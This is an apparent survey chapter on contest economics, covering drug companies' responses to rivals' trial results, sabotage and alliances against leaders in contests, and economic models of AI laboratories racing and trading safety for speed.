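If the trial costs 120 million, the company should go ahead when it has no news of the rival's result, whether the two drugs are similar or unrelated. If they are unrelated, it should quit after the rival succeeds, because its own chance of success stays at 20 percent while the prize halves. If they are similar, it should quit after the rival fails, because its own chance falls to 10 percent. It should continue after a similar drug succeeds, because its chance rises to 60 percent, which more than makes up for losing half the market.

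The lost market can outweigh the good news even when the drugs are similar, but only if the second drug would earn very little. In this example, the rival's success would be worse than its failure only if the second drug earned less than 167 million, a sixth of what it would earn alone.

So a researcher who counts how many companies quit after a rival's success, without separating similar drugs from unrelated ones, may find no effect because the two responses cancel out.

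### After a rival fails

Krieger (2021) separated rivals this way in *Trials and Terminations*. He defined a project as one drug for one disease and followed 10,639 projects that entered phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. Phase II is usually the first serious test of whether a drug works in patients, and only about 16 percent of the projects that start it eventually win US approval.

Krieger treated two projects as sharing a market if they aimed at the same disease, and as sharing a technology if they acted on the same molecule in the body in the same way. He compared projects whose rival had given up in the previous six months with projects of the same age, for the same disease, that had no such recent news. In any quarter, a company had a 1.2 percent chance of abandoning the average project. The table shows how a rival's failure changed that chance, with plausible ranges calculated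 from his estimates and standard errors.

| Failed rival | Change in rate of quitting | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Same disease, same technology | +109% | +72% to +155% |
| Different disease, same technology | +17% | +5% to +31% |
| Same disease, different technology | −5% | −14% to +5% |

The first two results can't be due to discouragement, because a rival's failure leaves other companies as much of the market as before, or more. They seem to have quit because they now thought their own drugs were less likely to work.

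A few developers have publicly cited a rival's failure as their reason for stopping a trial. In 2018, Incyte announced that epacadostat, its cancer drug that blocks an enzyme called IDO, had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of its own IDO drug, citing the failure of a competitor's trial. Bristol-Myers Squibb closed three trials of another IDO drug, which it had obtained in a $1.25 billion acquisition.

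But two similar drugs might fail at about the same time without either company learning from the other. Krieger checked for this by looking only at young projects, most of which couldn't yet have finished their first phase II trial, and found about the same effect. Companies also didn't quit more often in the nine months before the rival's announcement. Coincidence is therefore unlikely to explain the doubling.

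The third row of the table comes closest to testing discouragement. When a rival's drug uses a different technology, its failure reveals little about a company's own drug, so the main effect is to remove a competitor. If strong competition had been discouraging companies, they should have become less likely to quit after such a failure, but on average that likelihood hardly changed.

This is weak evidence against discouragement because one failure seldom changed the competition much. For the typical disease, companies were developing drugs with more than ten different technologies, and such failures were so common that more than half of the quarterly observations came within six months of one. When Krieger looked at diseases with fewer competing projects, or fewer drugs already on the market, companies were significantly more likely to continue after a rival with a different technology failed,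 so competition did matter to them when losing a rival could bring them close to a monopoly.

Extra rivals may even make a project more attractive, because a company can learn from their expensive experiments without paying for them. Krieger found that companies were about 24 percent more likely to abandon a project at any given time if an above-average number of rivals shared its technology. He takes this as a sign that companies try weaker drugs when they expect to learn from rivals. Alternatively, companies may lose interest sooner when they have many rivals. But when a drug with the same technology failed in another disease, companies that still had many such rivals were much less likely to respond by quitting, which fits his explanation better.

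A company's response also depended on how much it already knew about its own drug. Companies with projects in phase III, the larger and later trials, showed no measurable reaction when a rival failed in phase II.

Even at the doubled rate, a company had only about a 2.5 percent chance of quitting in a given quarter. Krieger estimates that without learning from rivals, companies would have abandoned about 5 percent fewer projects (129 out of 2,550). Based on the cost of a typical trial, though, he estimates that companies redirected more than $2 billion.

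### After a rival succeeds

A rival's success is a better test of discouragement than its failure, because success puts the rival ahead. The newest evidence comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who studied whether companies started phase II trials after learning the phase II results of related drugs. The table shows the percentage-point change in the probability of starting a trial when the number of rivals' successes or failures was one standard deviation higher.

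| Rivals' phase II results | Drugs that work in a similar way | Drugs in the same therapeutic class |
|---|---|---|
| More successes | +1.65 | −1.08 |
| More failures | −1.17 | +1.86 |

All four changes are in the direction the worked example predicts. Companies started more trials when a similar drug had succeeded, and fewer when a competing treatment had. The fall of 1.08 percentage points after a competing treatment's success is the clearest sign of discouragement in these studies, because that success reduced the prize without teaching the company much about its own drug. A competing drug's failure may encourage companies more than its success discourages them, but the measured difference is small and could be due to chance.

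Garfinkel, Hammoudeh and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and Executive Compensation*, found that after the US drug regulator gave a company's drug a Breakthrough Therapy Designation, the company's rivals gave their executives more pay in share options and later increased their development of new drugs. The designation is meant to speed up the development of promising treatments. Options gain value when the share price rises a lot and are never worth less than zero, so they reward executives for taking risks. The rivals' response therefore resembles that of a laggard who gambles to catch up rather than give up. But the rivals could also be developing more drugs because they are retreating from the original race and moving into diseases where nobody is ahead of them.

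A rival's progress also seems to matter. *Rival signals and project selection* examines how the 15 largest pharmaceutical companies decided which drugs to move from laboratory tests into human trials between 1999 and 2016. The companies were less likely to choose a drug when rivals had early-stage projects for the same market, but more likely when rivals had late-stage ones.

The patent-race models predict the opposite, since a rival in late-stage trials has a much larger lead. The result makes sense if a company learns little from a rival's early-stage project except that it will have competition. A late-stage project has passed several tests, so it is better evidence that the disease is treatable.

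According to Cambridge Judge Business School's summary of the study for managers, rivals' early-stage projects influenced which drugs companies chose but not whether those drugs succeeded. The school advises companies to give news of such projects less weight, or none. That advice goes too far, because a rival's project may reduce a drug's earnings even if it has no effect on whether the drug works.

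### Waiting for someone else to go first

Companies that can learn from each other's trials may slow down without being discouraged. In the worked example, a company with a similar drug earns an average profit of 20 million dollars if it runs its trial at the same time as its rival. If it waits and runs the trial only if the rival succeeds, it earns 180 million one time in five, or 36 million on average. With unrelated drugs, waiting raises the average profit from 60 million to 64 million, because the company can avoid a market that the rival has already taken.

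Each company would therefore like the other to go first, as long as it loses little by waiting. Cunningham and colleagues show that companies are more tempted to wait when they are more likely to see each other's results.

They tested the idea using a US rule that, from 2017, strengthened the duty to publish trial results. The share of completed phase II trials with results published within two years rose from 68 to 78 percent. Most of the increase came from unsuccessful trials, which companies had been more likely to leave unpublished. The median length of a phase II trial also rose, from about 700 days to about 900. The share of phase I trials that companies followed with another trial within a year fell from nearly 70 percent to less than half. Cancer trials that had run for two years were using fewer than four hospitals or other sites on average, down from about eight.

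These comparisons are between time periods, and Cunningham and colleagues accept that rising costs or changes in how companies run trials could explain part of the slowdown. Their stronger evidence is that after the rule took effect, but not before, companies were less likely to start a trial when many related trials had finished but not yet reported results. A general rise in costs wouldn't produce that pattern.

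An earlier law had a similar result. *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation* (Hsu, Lee and colleagues, 2021) studied the 2007 act that first required companies to publish detailed trial results. Afterwards, companies suspended significantly more projects and started fewer new ones. Hsu and colleagues attribute this to learning from other companies' results.

Krieger assumed that drug companies don't wait for each other, because waiting uses up patent life. That assumption may have been true in the years he studied, which ended before the 2017 rule. If it wasn't, some companies in his data had already slowed their projects before the rival's failure gave them a reason to quit.

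When a company spends less while a rival is ahead, outsiders can't tell from the spending alone whether it is discouraged or waiting to see how the rival does. If the rival succeeds with a similar approach, a waiting company will increase its spending again, while a discouraged one will be even less inclined to.

### What trial records leave out

Companies don't always announce that they have abandoned a project. Of the projects that Krieger could follow for long enough, companies officially abandoned 37 percent and moved 20 percent into phase III. Many of the others were what Krieger calls zombie projects, still listed as active although nobody had reported any progress for years. When he counted these as abandoned, the rate of quitting rose from 1.2 to 4 percent per quarter, but rivals' failures had similar effects, so the zombie projects don't undermine his main result.

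The stated reasons for stopping are not very informative either. Krieger reports that companies most often cite disappointing effectiveness or safety. Epistemic AI (2026), in a press release about its own analysis of 3,180 terminated trials, says that business decisions and changes to a company's portfolio are now the most common reasons in phases II and III. A business decision could reflect discouragement because a rival has taken the market, but it could also mean that the company needs the money for a better drug or that its new managers prefer a different disease.

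The records also count projects rather than spending. Suppose a company spends 100 million dollars on each of three drugs. If it drops one after a rival's success and divides the money between the other two, the records show that it has left a race, even though its total research spending hasn't changed. If it keeps all three but halves the budget of the one that has fallen behind, the records may not show the cut. Cunningham and colleagues' count of trial sites comes closer to measuring effort, but a company can use fewer sites because it needs fewer patients.

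The records of abandoned projects also don't show how much a second entrant can still earn. In the patent-race models the loser gets nothing, but a drug company that comes second may still earn a good return, like golfers competing for second prize behind a star. In the worked example, after a rival's success, a company with a similar drug should go ahead with its $120 million trial if the drug would earn at least $200 million, a fifth of what it would earn as the only one on the market. A company with an unrelated drug would need $600 million, because its chance of success is a third as high.

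## Attacks and alliances against the leader

A drug company whose rival is ahead can continue, wait or quit. In other contests, a competitor can also damage its rival. In the 1890s, the National Cash Register Company employed salesmen who followed rival firms' salesmen from shop to shop and talked customers into cancelling their orders. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015) uses this as an example of sabotage, which economists define as a costly act that lowers a rival's chance of winning.

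In a contest between two, harming the rival helps a contestant in much the same way as working harder. With three or more, an attacker has to choose a target, and the attack also helps the other rivals. Weaker contestants may also join forces against the leader.

### The three-person duel

The economist Martin Shubik described the problem in 1954 with a three-person duel. Suppose Dora hits her target 80 percent of the time, Eric 60 percent and Finn 40 percent. Before each shot, a draw decides which survivor fires, and the last one alive wins.

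Each of them wants to face the weaker opponent at the end, so each aims at the stronger one. Dora would beat Finn 67 percent of the time and Eric 57 percent, so she aims at Eric. Eric would beat Finn 60 percent of the time and Dora 43 percent, so he aims at Dora. Finn would beat Eric 40 percent of the time and Dora 33 percent, so he also aims at Dora.

Dora makes the first hit with probability 80/(80 + 60 + 40), or 44 percent. Otherwise Eric or Finn hits her first. If she hits Eric, she still has a two-thirds chance of beating Finn, so her overall chance of winning is two thirds of 44 percent, or 30 percent. The table compares this with a duel in which everyone picks a target at random.

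| | Accuracy | Chance if all aim at the stronger opponent | Chance if all aim at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 80% | 30% | 44% |
| Eric | 60% | 33% | 33% |
| Finn | 40% | 37% | 22% |

The best shot now has the worst odds, and the worst shot has the best. Nobody gains by aiming elsewhere or missing on purpose.

But this reversal happens only when the rivals are fairly close in accuracy. If the accuracies are 90, 30 and 20 percent, Eric and Finn still both aim at Dora, yet she wins 53 percent of the time. Their targeting lowers her chances from the 64 percent she would have if everyone aimed at random, but she is so much more accurate that she remains the clear favourite.

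### Why the ablest attract attacks

In most contests, a single attack doesn't eliminate a rival. Suppose Tom has to beat both Ruth and a third pupil, Sam, to win the scholarship. He has a 20 percent chance of beating Ruth and a 60 percent chance of beating Sam, so if the two results are independent, he has a 12 percent chance of beating both. Hiding a rival's notes would raise his chance of beating that rival by 10 percentage points. His chance of winning the scholarship would rise to 18 percent if he hid Ruth's notes, but only to 14 percent if he hid Sam's. Hiding Sam's notes helps less because beating Sam only matters if Tom also beats Ruth, which he probably won't.

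Münster's *Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation* (2006) builds this reasoning into a rank-order tournament with at least three contestants who know each other's abilities. A contestant's output is their own work, minus the damage others do to it, plus luck. In equilibrium, contestants direct more sabotage at rivals with higher expected output.

If a given total amount of sabotage takes a contestant the same effort however it is divided among rivals, and everyone attacks everyone else to some extent, all the contestants end up with the same chance of winning, however able they are. If Ruth's chance were higher than Sam's, their rival Tom could improve his own chance by moving some of his sabotage from Sam to Ruth, with no extra effort. He would keep doing this until Ruth and Sam were equally likely to win.

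As in the duel, sabotage can equalize the contestants' chances only up to a point. In Münster's worked example, when one able contestant faces two weaker ones, all three can have equal chances only if the weaker contestants' costs of work and sabotage are at most 1.6 times the leader's. With four weaker rivals, the limit is 1.88, and it stays below 2 however many there are. Beyond the limit, the weaker contestants aim all their sabotage at the leader, who is still the most likely to win.

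In Münster's model, sabotage by third parties can erase one contestant's lead over another but can't reverse it. Chen (2003), in *Sabotage in Promotion Tournaments*, also finds that abler members of an organisation suffer more attacks, but in his model they may not have the best chance of promotion. Chen allows some people to be better at sabotage than others, and the harm from one attack depends on how many other attacks the victim is already suffering.

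Contestants sometimes gain more by attacking someone other than the strongest rival. Münster shows that contestants attack a rival more if that rival is easy to harm, such as a new employee who depends on colleagues for information. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a model of team contests in which it is best to attack the other team's weakest member, because a small drop in that member's contribution hurts the team most. Contestants also attack the weak when everyone except the worst performer gets a prize, because they only need to beat one person.

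### An attack that helps everyone else

Sabotage has a drawback that ordinary effort doesn't, because weakening one rival also helps the others. Suppose several contestants each hold 100 raffle tickets, and one of them can either buy 50 more or destroy 50 of a single rival's. The table shows how many percentage points each choice adds to that contestant's chance of winning.

| Number of contestants | Buying 50 tickets | Destroying 50 of one rival's |
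|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.0 | 16.7 |
| 3 | 9.5 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 0.5 |

With two contestants, sabotage is the better choice if both options take the same resources. With three, sabotage lowers the victim's chance of winning by 13.3 percentage points, but the saboteur splits this gain equally with the third contestant, who contributed nothing. With ten, eight bystanders each gain as much as the saboteur. Each potential saboteur would therefore prefer that someone else carry out the attack.

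Konrad set out this argument in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests* (2000) and concluded that sabotage is a "small number" phenomenon. *Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage* gives a precise version for a tournament with three contestants. A contestant gains as much from a small increase in their own output as from reducing each rival's output by the same amount.

Advertisements that attack the leading firm can also benefit rivals that didn't pay for them. Chowdhury and Gürtler report that the soup maker Progresso ran advertisements pointing out that 95 of Campbell's soups contained the flavouring MSG, and that Campbell's US soup sales fell by 4 to 5 percent. Some of those customers may have gone to soup makers other than Progresso.

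Free-riding deters attacks less when there is a dominant leader, if a single attack can do more damage to a larger rival. In a raffle, destroying a rival's ticket helps the attacker equally, whichever rival held it. But suppose a leader holds 400 tickets, four followers hold 100 each, and an attack destroys half of the victim's tickets. A follower could raise its chance of winning from 12.5 to 13.3 percent by attacking another follower, or to 16.7 percent by attacking the leader. If it attacked the leader, the other three followers would still gain as much as it did.

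The size of the prize also affects the choice between work and sabotage. In his review *Sabotage in Contests*, Amegashie (2013) describes his own model, in which two players can raise each other's costs before they compete. When the prize is small, neither player sabotages the other. Above a certain value, a bigger prize leads to more sabotage but no additional work.

### When weaker contestants combine

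An alliance could solve the free-rider problem if its members shared the effort of opposing the leader. In 1998, Skaperdas examined when two of three contestants gain by joining forces. The answer is simple under the Tullock formula if the two allies' outputs are already fixed and can be added together.

Suppose the leader has an output of 50 and two weaker contestants have 25 each. The table shows each weaker contestant's chance of getting the prize, assuming that allies who win toss a coin for it.

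| Decisiveness | Competing separately | In an alliance |
|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.5 | 29.3% | 25% |
| *r* = 1 | 25% | 25% |
| *r* = 2 | 16.7% | 25% |

The alliance helps only if *r* is above 1, because doubling output then more than doubles its weight in the formula. In a raffle, where *r* is 1, two people who pool their tickets have the same combined chance of winning as before.

The allies may not settle for a coin toss once they have won. If they instead compete in a raffle for a prize worth 100, each will spend 25 and make a net gain of only 25 on average. When *r* is 2, joining the alliance is then worth 12.5 to each, less than the 16.7 each could expect alone. Two contestants who would both benefit from defeating the leader may therefore not form an alliance, because they can't trust each other to share the prize afterwards.

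Even a reliable agreement to share the prize reduces each ally's incentive to spend. In the contest for the engineering contract, a star with a unit cost of 0.5 faces two ordinary firms. If the ordinary firms compete separately, each spends 16 million dollars, wins 20 percent of the time and gains 4 million on average. Suppose instead that these two firms agree to split the contract equally if either wins, but each still chooses its own budget. Each then pays for all of its own work but gets only half of the benefit, so its spending falls to 4 million.

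The allies' combined chance of winning drops from 40 to 20 percent, but each saves so much on design work that its average gain rises to 6 million. The star benefits even more, since its chance of winning rises from 60 to 80 percent. In practice the alliance is an agreement to make less effort, though an outsider might think it was formed against the star.

*A survey of experimental research on contests, all-pay auctions and tournaments* reports that players in Silipo's patent-race experiment also tended to stop cooperating as they approached the finish if the prize was small. Each race had only two players, so the experiment did not test whether two laggards would combine against a leader.

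### Fouls in football, judo and horse racing

Companies and employees usually hide sabotage, but referees record it. Most of the field evidence therefore comes from sport.

*Sabotage in Tournaments with Heterogeneous Contestants* (2013), by Deutscher, Frick and colleagues, starts from a model of a match between a favourite and an underdog. The favourite gains more from playing well, so it puts more effort into that, while the underdog is more tempted to foul. Chowdhury and Gürtler report that the paper's data from German professional football fit the model. But weaker teams also tend to have the ball less, which gives them more chances to foul even if they are no more willing to.

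*Sabotage in dynamic tournaments with heterogeneous contestants* finds a different pattern in European football once it takes the score into account. It measures sabotage by fouls and yellow and red cards, and uses betting odds to identify the favourite. When losing badly, favourites were more willing than underdogs to increase their unsporting play. Yellow cards were most common when the teams were one goal apart. The closeness of the score seems to matter as well as ability, perhaps because a foul is more likely to change the result in a close game.

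From 2009, judo referees no longer penalised a fighter's first act of sabotage, which here means breaking up an opponent's attack by means that the rules forbid. Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter (2012) compared 1,422 fights from the world championships before and after the change, and found a large increase in sabotage. Lower-ranked fighters committed more of it, and higher-ranked fighters were more often the victims.

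The increase is good evidence that fighters respond to how severely sabotage is punished. The pattern by rank is harder to interpret, because a stronger opponent attacks more, and a fighter under attack has more reason to break the rules. A judo fight, like a football match, also has only two sides, so it can show whether underdogs resort to sabotage, but not whether contestants with several rivals attack the strongest or leave that to someone else.

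Evidence from horse races, which have many contestants, doesn't support a simple rule that contestants attack the leader. Amegashie describes a study by Brown and Chowdhury of 9,646 British races in 2010. Officials considered 2,564 allegations of interference, such as bumping another horse or forcing it off its line, and found the jockey guilty in 847 cases, about one for every 11 races. Interference was substantially more common in handicap races, where the better horses carry extra weight to make the field more even. Chowdhury and Gürtler add that interference was less common when the horses differed more in ability.

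If jockeys interfere mainly when the result is in doubt, a dominant horse may be safer than a slight favourite. But evenly matched horses also run closer together, so some of the extra interference may be accidental collisions.

An experiment on birds avoids some of these difficulties. Male bowerbirds attract females with decorated structures called bowers, and they often wreck each other's. Chowdhury and Gürtler report that males did more damage to rivals' bowers when researchers had added extra berries to them. The berries made a male look more successful without changing his ability or behaviour, so they are a more convincing explanation for the attacks than a fighter's rank is for attacks in judo.

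### Sabotage in the laboratory

In a three-person laboratory experiment over several rounds by Gürtler and colleagues (2013), players attacked those who were ahead at the start of the final round more heavily than the others. In another laboratory experiment, Harbring and colleagues (2007) put people of high and low ability into the same contest. Amegashie reports that the high-ability players sabotaged each other more than they sabotaged the low-ability ones, so the attacks on strong players came partly from other strong players and not only from weaker ones.

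Attacks may also provoke revenge. In Harbring's experiment, players sabotaged less when they could find out who had attacked them. In *An Experimental Test of Sabotage in Tournaments*, Vandegrift and Yavas (2010) had people do a real task against either the same opponent each time or a new one. People with a fixed opponent sabotaged less often but more heavily when they did. A small group of rivals who meet repeatedly may therefore have long periods of peace and occasional serious attacks.

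Free-riding has been tested much less. Harbring and Irlenbusch (2008) found that the number of contestants made no difference to sabotage. This does not contradict Konrad, whose argument did not apply to their experiment because each act of sabotage reduced the output of all the opponents at once, leaving no bystanders to benefit.

### What attacks do to effort

Attacks on the leader can remove the discouragement effect. In Münster's model, when sabotage evens out the chances of winning, a weaker contestant gains exactly as much from an extra unit of work as in a contest among equals. Weaker contestants still work less than the leader, but only because work is harder for them.

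The remedy wastes a lot of output, though. In Münster's worked example with three contestants, sabotage destroys half of everything they produce. With six contestants, free-riding reduces the loss to a fifth. In the two-firm raffle, facing a rival twice as able reduced a firm's spending by only 11 percent. An employer with three moderately unequal workers might well prefer some discouragement to this much sabotage.

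The leader also spends more than the others for the same one-in-three chance of promotion. In the same example, if each unit of work or sabotage costs the others 1.6 times as much as it costs the leader, the leader spends 1.6 times as much in total as each of them. The leader may then do better to take a job elsewhere, leaving the employer to promote someone less able. Unlike the politician who excluded Ada to raise more money, this employer loses the best candidate unintentionally. Münster points out that a fixed payment for taking part could keep the ablest in, but the employer would then overpay everyone else. His result also depends on how steeply the cost of additional work rises. If it rises steeply enough, abler contestants still gain more from taking part than others do.

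A larger prize may lead competitors to sabotage their rivals more as well as work harder. Football leagues increased the reward for a win from two points to three in the hope of more goals. *Sabotage in Tournaments*, by Garicano and Palacios-Huerta, compares how teams behaved in the league and in a competition whose rules hadn't changed. The teams played more attacking football but also committed more fouls, and they scored about as many goals as before.

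Contestants who expect attacks may also avoid taking the lead. In the experiment by Gürtler and colleagues, players worked less in the early rounds when being ahead would make them a target, and worked more when the experimenters hid the interim results. In an experiment by Carpenter and colleagues (2010), people did clerical work and then judged each other's output. They could under-report a rival's work without penalty, and many who expected their rivals to do this made less effort.

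These results complicate the case for public leaderboards. Contestants on Kaggle and in the Illinois student contests were more active when they could see the standings, but they had no easy way to damage a rival's entry. Charness and colleagues (2014) studied people who received a fixed wage. Telling them their rank made them work harder, but they worked significantly less hard when they could also pay to spoil each other's results.

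## Economic models of the race between AI laboratories

Unlike a saboteur, who harms a chosen rival, a laboratory that builds a dangerous technology carelessly may harm itself and all its rivals. Most economic models of the AI race start from this possibility. In these models, a laboratory can usually go faster by taking less care, but a disaster at any laboratory would end the contest for everyone.

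### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published an early model, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. In it, several teams race to build transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the whole economy. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains, the teams differ in capability, and each decides how much speed to give up for safety. The fastest team wins, and its level of safety determines the chance of disaster. The model also includes enmity, or how much a team minds losing to a rival.

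Suppose a team's speed is its capability minus its safety level, and its safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, and both know this. Each values a rival's safe victory half as much as its own. The leader can choose a safety level of 0.6. To overtake it, the follower would have to cut its own safety level to just below 0.3, which would give it about a 30 percent chance of the full value. If it loses, it has a 60 percent chance of half the value, which is worth as much, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader chose 0.7, the follower would gain by overtaking. The leader therefore stays at 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40 percent.

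In this model, a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader. If the follower's capability were 0.7 instead of 0.5, the leader would have to lower its safety to 0.2, and the chance of disaster would be 80 percent.

Adding teams makes the race closer, because the best two are likely to be nearer each other in capability. The table shows the chance of disaster when capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

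| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everybody knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know how close their rivals are, because a team without that knowledge can't count on a small cut in safety to win.

Teams in this model can be unequal, but the model can't show a dominant rival discouraging the others. Teams choose how careful to be, not how much to spend, so a weak team can't save money by trying less. Naudé and Dimitri (2020) let teams choose their spending, and treat the race as an all-pay contest in which every team has to invest in research and the winner takes everything. They expect the field to stay small because only the most competitive teams take part. This resembles the lobbying auction in which Carla bid nothing because Ada and Ben valued the favour more.

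### The racing hurdle

Gan models the period in which AI speeds up its own development. This period begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A laboratory that slows down has more time to learn about safety before its AI reaches each new level of capability, but it is also exposed for longer to the danger of the AI it already has.

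A catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out all of them. Otherwise, each keeps a business of the same value, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership. The chances of winning follow the logit form, with arrival dates in place of outputs, so they depend only on the gaps between the dates. Each month of lead multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by *e* to the power κ. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies the odds by 2.5. A laboratory a year ahead of two level rivals would have a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with one in three if all were level.

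The racing hurdle is the amount by which one more month of delay has to reduce the danger before a laboratory will accept it. Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when that probability is small. For *N* equal laboratories, the hurdle is

$$N r + \kappa (N-1)\pi$$

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, which Gan sets at 0.25 percent, and π is the prize's share of the laboratories' combined potential gains.

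The formula comes from comparing what a laboratory gains and loses by arriving a month earlier. It gains *r* from getting its money sooner and κ(*N* − 1)π/*N* from better odds of winning. By speeding up alone, it adds only one *N*th of the danger that all the laboratories would add by speeding up together. It therefore slows down only if one *N*th of the danger that a common delay would remove is larger than its gain, so the hurdle is *N* times that gain.

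A rule that slowed every laboratory equally would leave their odds unchanged, so the industry as a whole would accept a month's delay for a reduction of only *r*, or 0.25 percent. The table shows the hurdles, in percent per month, when the prize is worth three times one laboratory's business.

| Laboratories | From *Nr* | From the contest | Racing hurdle | Share of computing power spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
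|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 1.0 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 95% | 81% |

With four laboratories, research reaches its ceiling, because the other 5 percent is reserved for safety.

These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. Gan chose κ so that three racing laboratories would spend exactly half their computing power on capability research, and took the 75 percent chance of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. We therefore can't use the model to estimate how much a real laboratory gains from a month's lead. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is instead 25 percent, the κ that reproduces the same behaviour is much smaller, and the hurdle for three laboratories is 1.7 percent.

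The share of the risk attributed to the contest also depends on how one calculates it. A common rule would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 6 percent. If each laboratory still ignored the danger to the others, making the prize independent of speed would achieve 91 percent of that reduction. If the laboratories already took that danger into account, the same change would contribute only the remaining 39 percent.

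In the model, safety measures that do not limit speed reduce risk less than one might expect. If every laboratory had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, three laboratories would respond by raising their capability research from 50 to 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54 percent.

### Why more rivals can speed up the race

Each newcomer makes the other laboratories go faster in Gan's baseline, whereas in the raffle between engineering firms each newcomer made the others spend less. Extra rivals reduce the reward for effort in both models, so the difference comes mostly from what a laboratory gives up by going faster.

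Suppose each laboratory's business is worth 100 billion dollars and the prize is worth 300 billion. With two equal laboratories, a month's lead raises a laboratory's chance of winning by about 1.9 percentage points, which is worth 5.6 billion dollars. The same lead is worth 5.0 billion with three laboratories and 4.2 billion with four. As laboratories are added, these amounts fall in the same proportion as each firm's spending did in the raffle.

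But a firm in the raffle bears the full burden of its own effort, however many rivals it has. In Gan's baseline, the total danger depends on how fast the laboratories go, not on how many there are. One laboratory's speed therefore adds half of the danger when there are two, a third when there are three and a quarter when there are four. With more rivals, each laboratory also has a smaller chance of the prize, and so less to lose in a catastrophe. As laboratories are added, the expected loss from going faster therefore falls more quickly than the reward.

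Gan also considers the case in which the danger from each laboratory does not depend on how many others there are. The formula then gives a hurdle of 7.5 percent for two laboratories, 8.3 percent for three, 8.0 percent for four and 7.5 percent for five. Beyond three, each additional laboratory slows the others slightly, as in the raffle. The total danger still rises in Gan's examples, because more laboratories could cause a catastrophe.

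Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, also finds that having more competitors can be safer. Each player decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions improve a player's chance of winning a Tullock contest but raise the chance of catastrophe, which depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions. Any player with tighter restrictions than that lowers its chance of winning without making the world safer, so in equilibrium everyone chooses the same restrictions. The player who most wants to win determines how tight they can be, because that player is the most tempted to loosen them.

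With more players, a small advantage is less likely to decide the winner, so players have less reason to be reckless. Polborn concludes that two is the worst number of competitors. The equilibrium condition supports this only when the gain from winning is no larger than the loss from a catastrophe. If the gain is three times the loss, the pressure to loosen restrictions is greatest with three players.

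Polborn's players may differ in how much they value the prize, but not in ability. Choosing a weaker technology doesn't save them any money, so they can't become discouraged in the usual sense.

Polborn also co-wrote a model with the opposite result. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes into speed and the danger rises. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

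Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This suggests that leaving is less attractive when it offers no protection from the worst outcome. The reasoning is consistent with discouragement in an ordinary contest, where a firm that leaves can at least keep its money.

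Giving each firm more resources, such as computing power, always makes AGI arrive sooner, but whether it makes the race safer or more dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is below or above the critical number. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources can make the race safer when there are few firms, because they can do more safety work as well as move faster. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the danger when there are few firms and reduce it when there are many.

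Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues focus on the number of firms and each firm's resources, not on one firm's lead over the rest. They find that a firm can sometimes gain by credibly promising to go slowly, because its competitors should then slow down too.

Gan's model makes that response less certain. If the prize is worth three times as much as a laboratory's business, a small slowdown by one of two laboratories makes the other slow down too. With three laboratories, it doesn't affect the others, and with four, the others would speed up if they weren't already at the ceiling. But if one of three laboratories almost stopped its capability research, the other two would cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 percent, still far above the 6 percent under a common rule.

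### When two firms stop

The laboratories in Gan's model choose a speed once and keep to it. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that watch each other and can stop development at any time but cannot restart it. The risk comes from developing the technology, so once both firms stop, they can keep earning money from what they have built without further danger.

Suppose another month of development would permanently raise a firm's profits by 3 percent if its rival stood still. The firm has a reason to continue as long as the risk of disaster is below 3 percent a month. Once the risk reaches 3 percent, it prefers to stop, provided its rival does too. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the rival will also stop, because it is then competing against a technology that no longer improves. So neither firm goes beyond that point, though competition may take them further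 than a monopolist would go.

The argument depends on each firm quickly detecting that its rival has stopped. If detection is very slow, a firm that stops can't expect its rival to respond in time, and there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. With faster detection, both always stop eventually, but each would prefer to stop second, so they may go somewhat too far while waiting for each other.

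Distrust can have the same effect as slow detection. If each firm thinks its rival is quite likely to be the kind that never stops, both race until disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can make matters worse at first, because each firm loses less by waiting to see whether the other stops.

Fear of coming second has a similar effect in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), where it leads competitors to undervalue waiting. The competitors in that model all learn about safety at the same rate, and the two firms in *Racing to Ruin* share the same profit formula. Because the rivals are alike in these ways, neither model can show how a weaker laboratory responds to a dominant one.

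### Leaders, laggards and hidden leads

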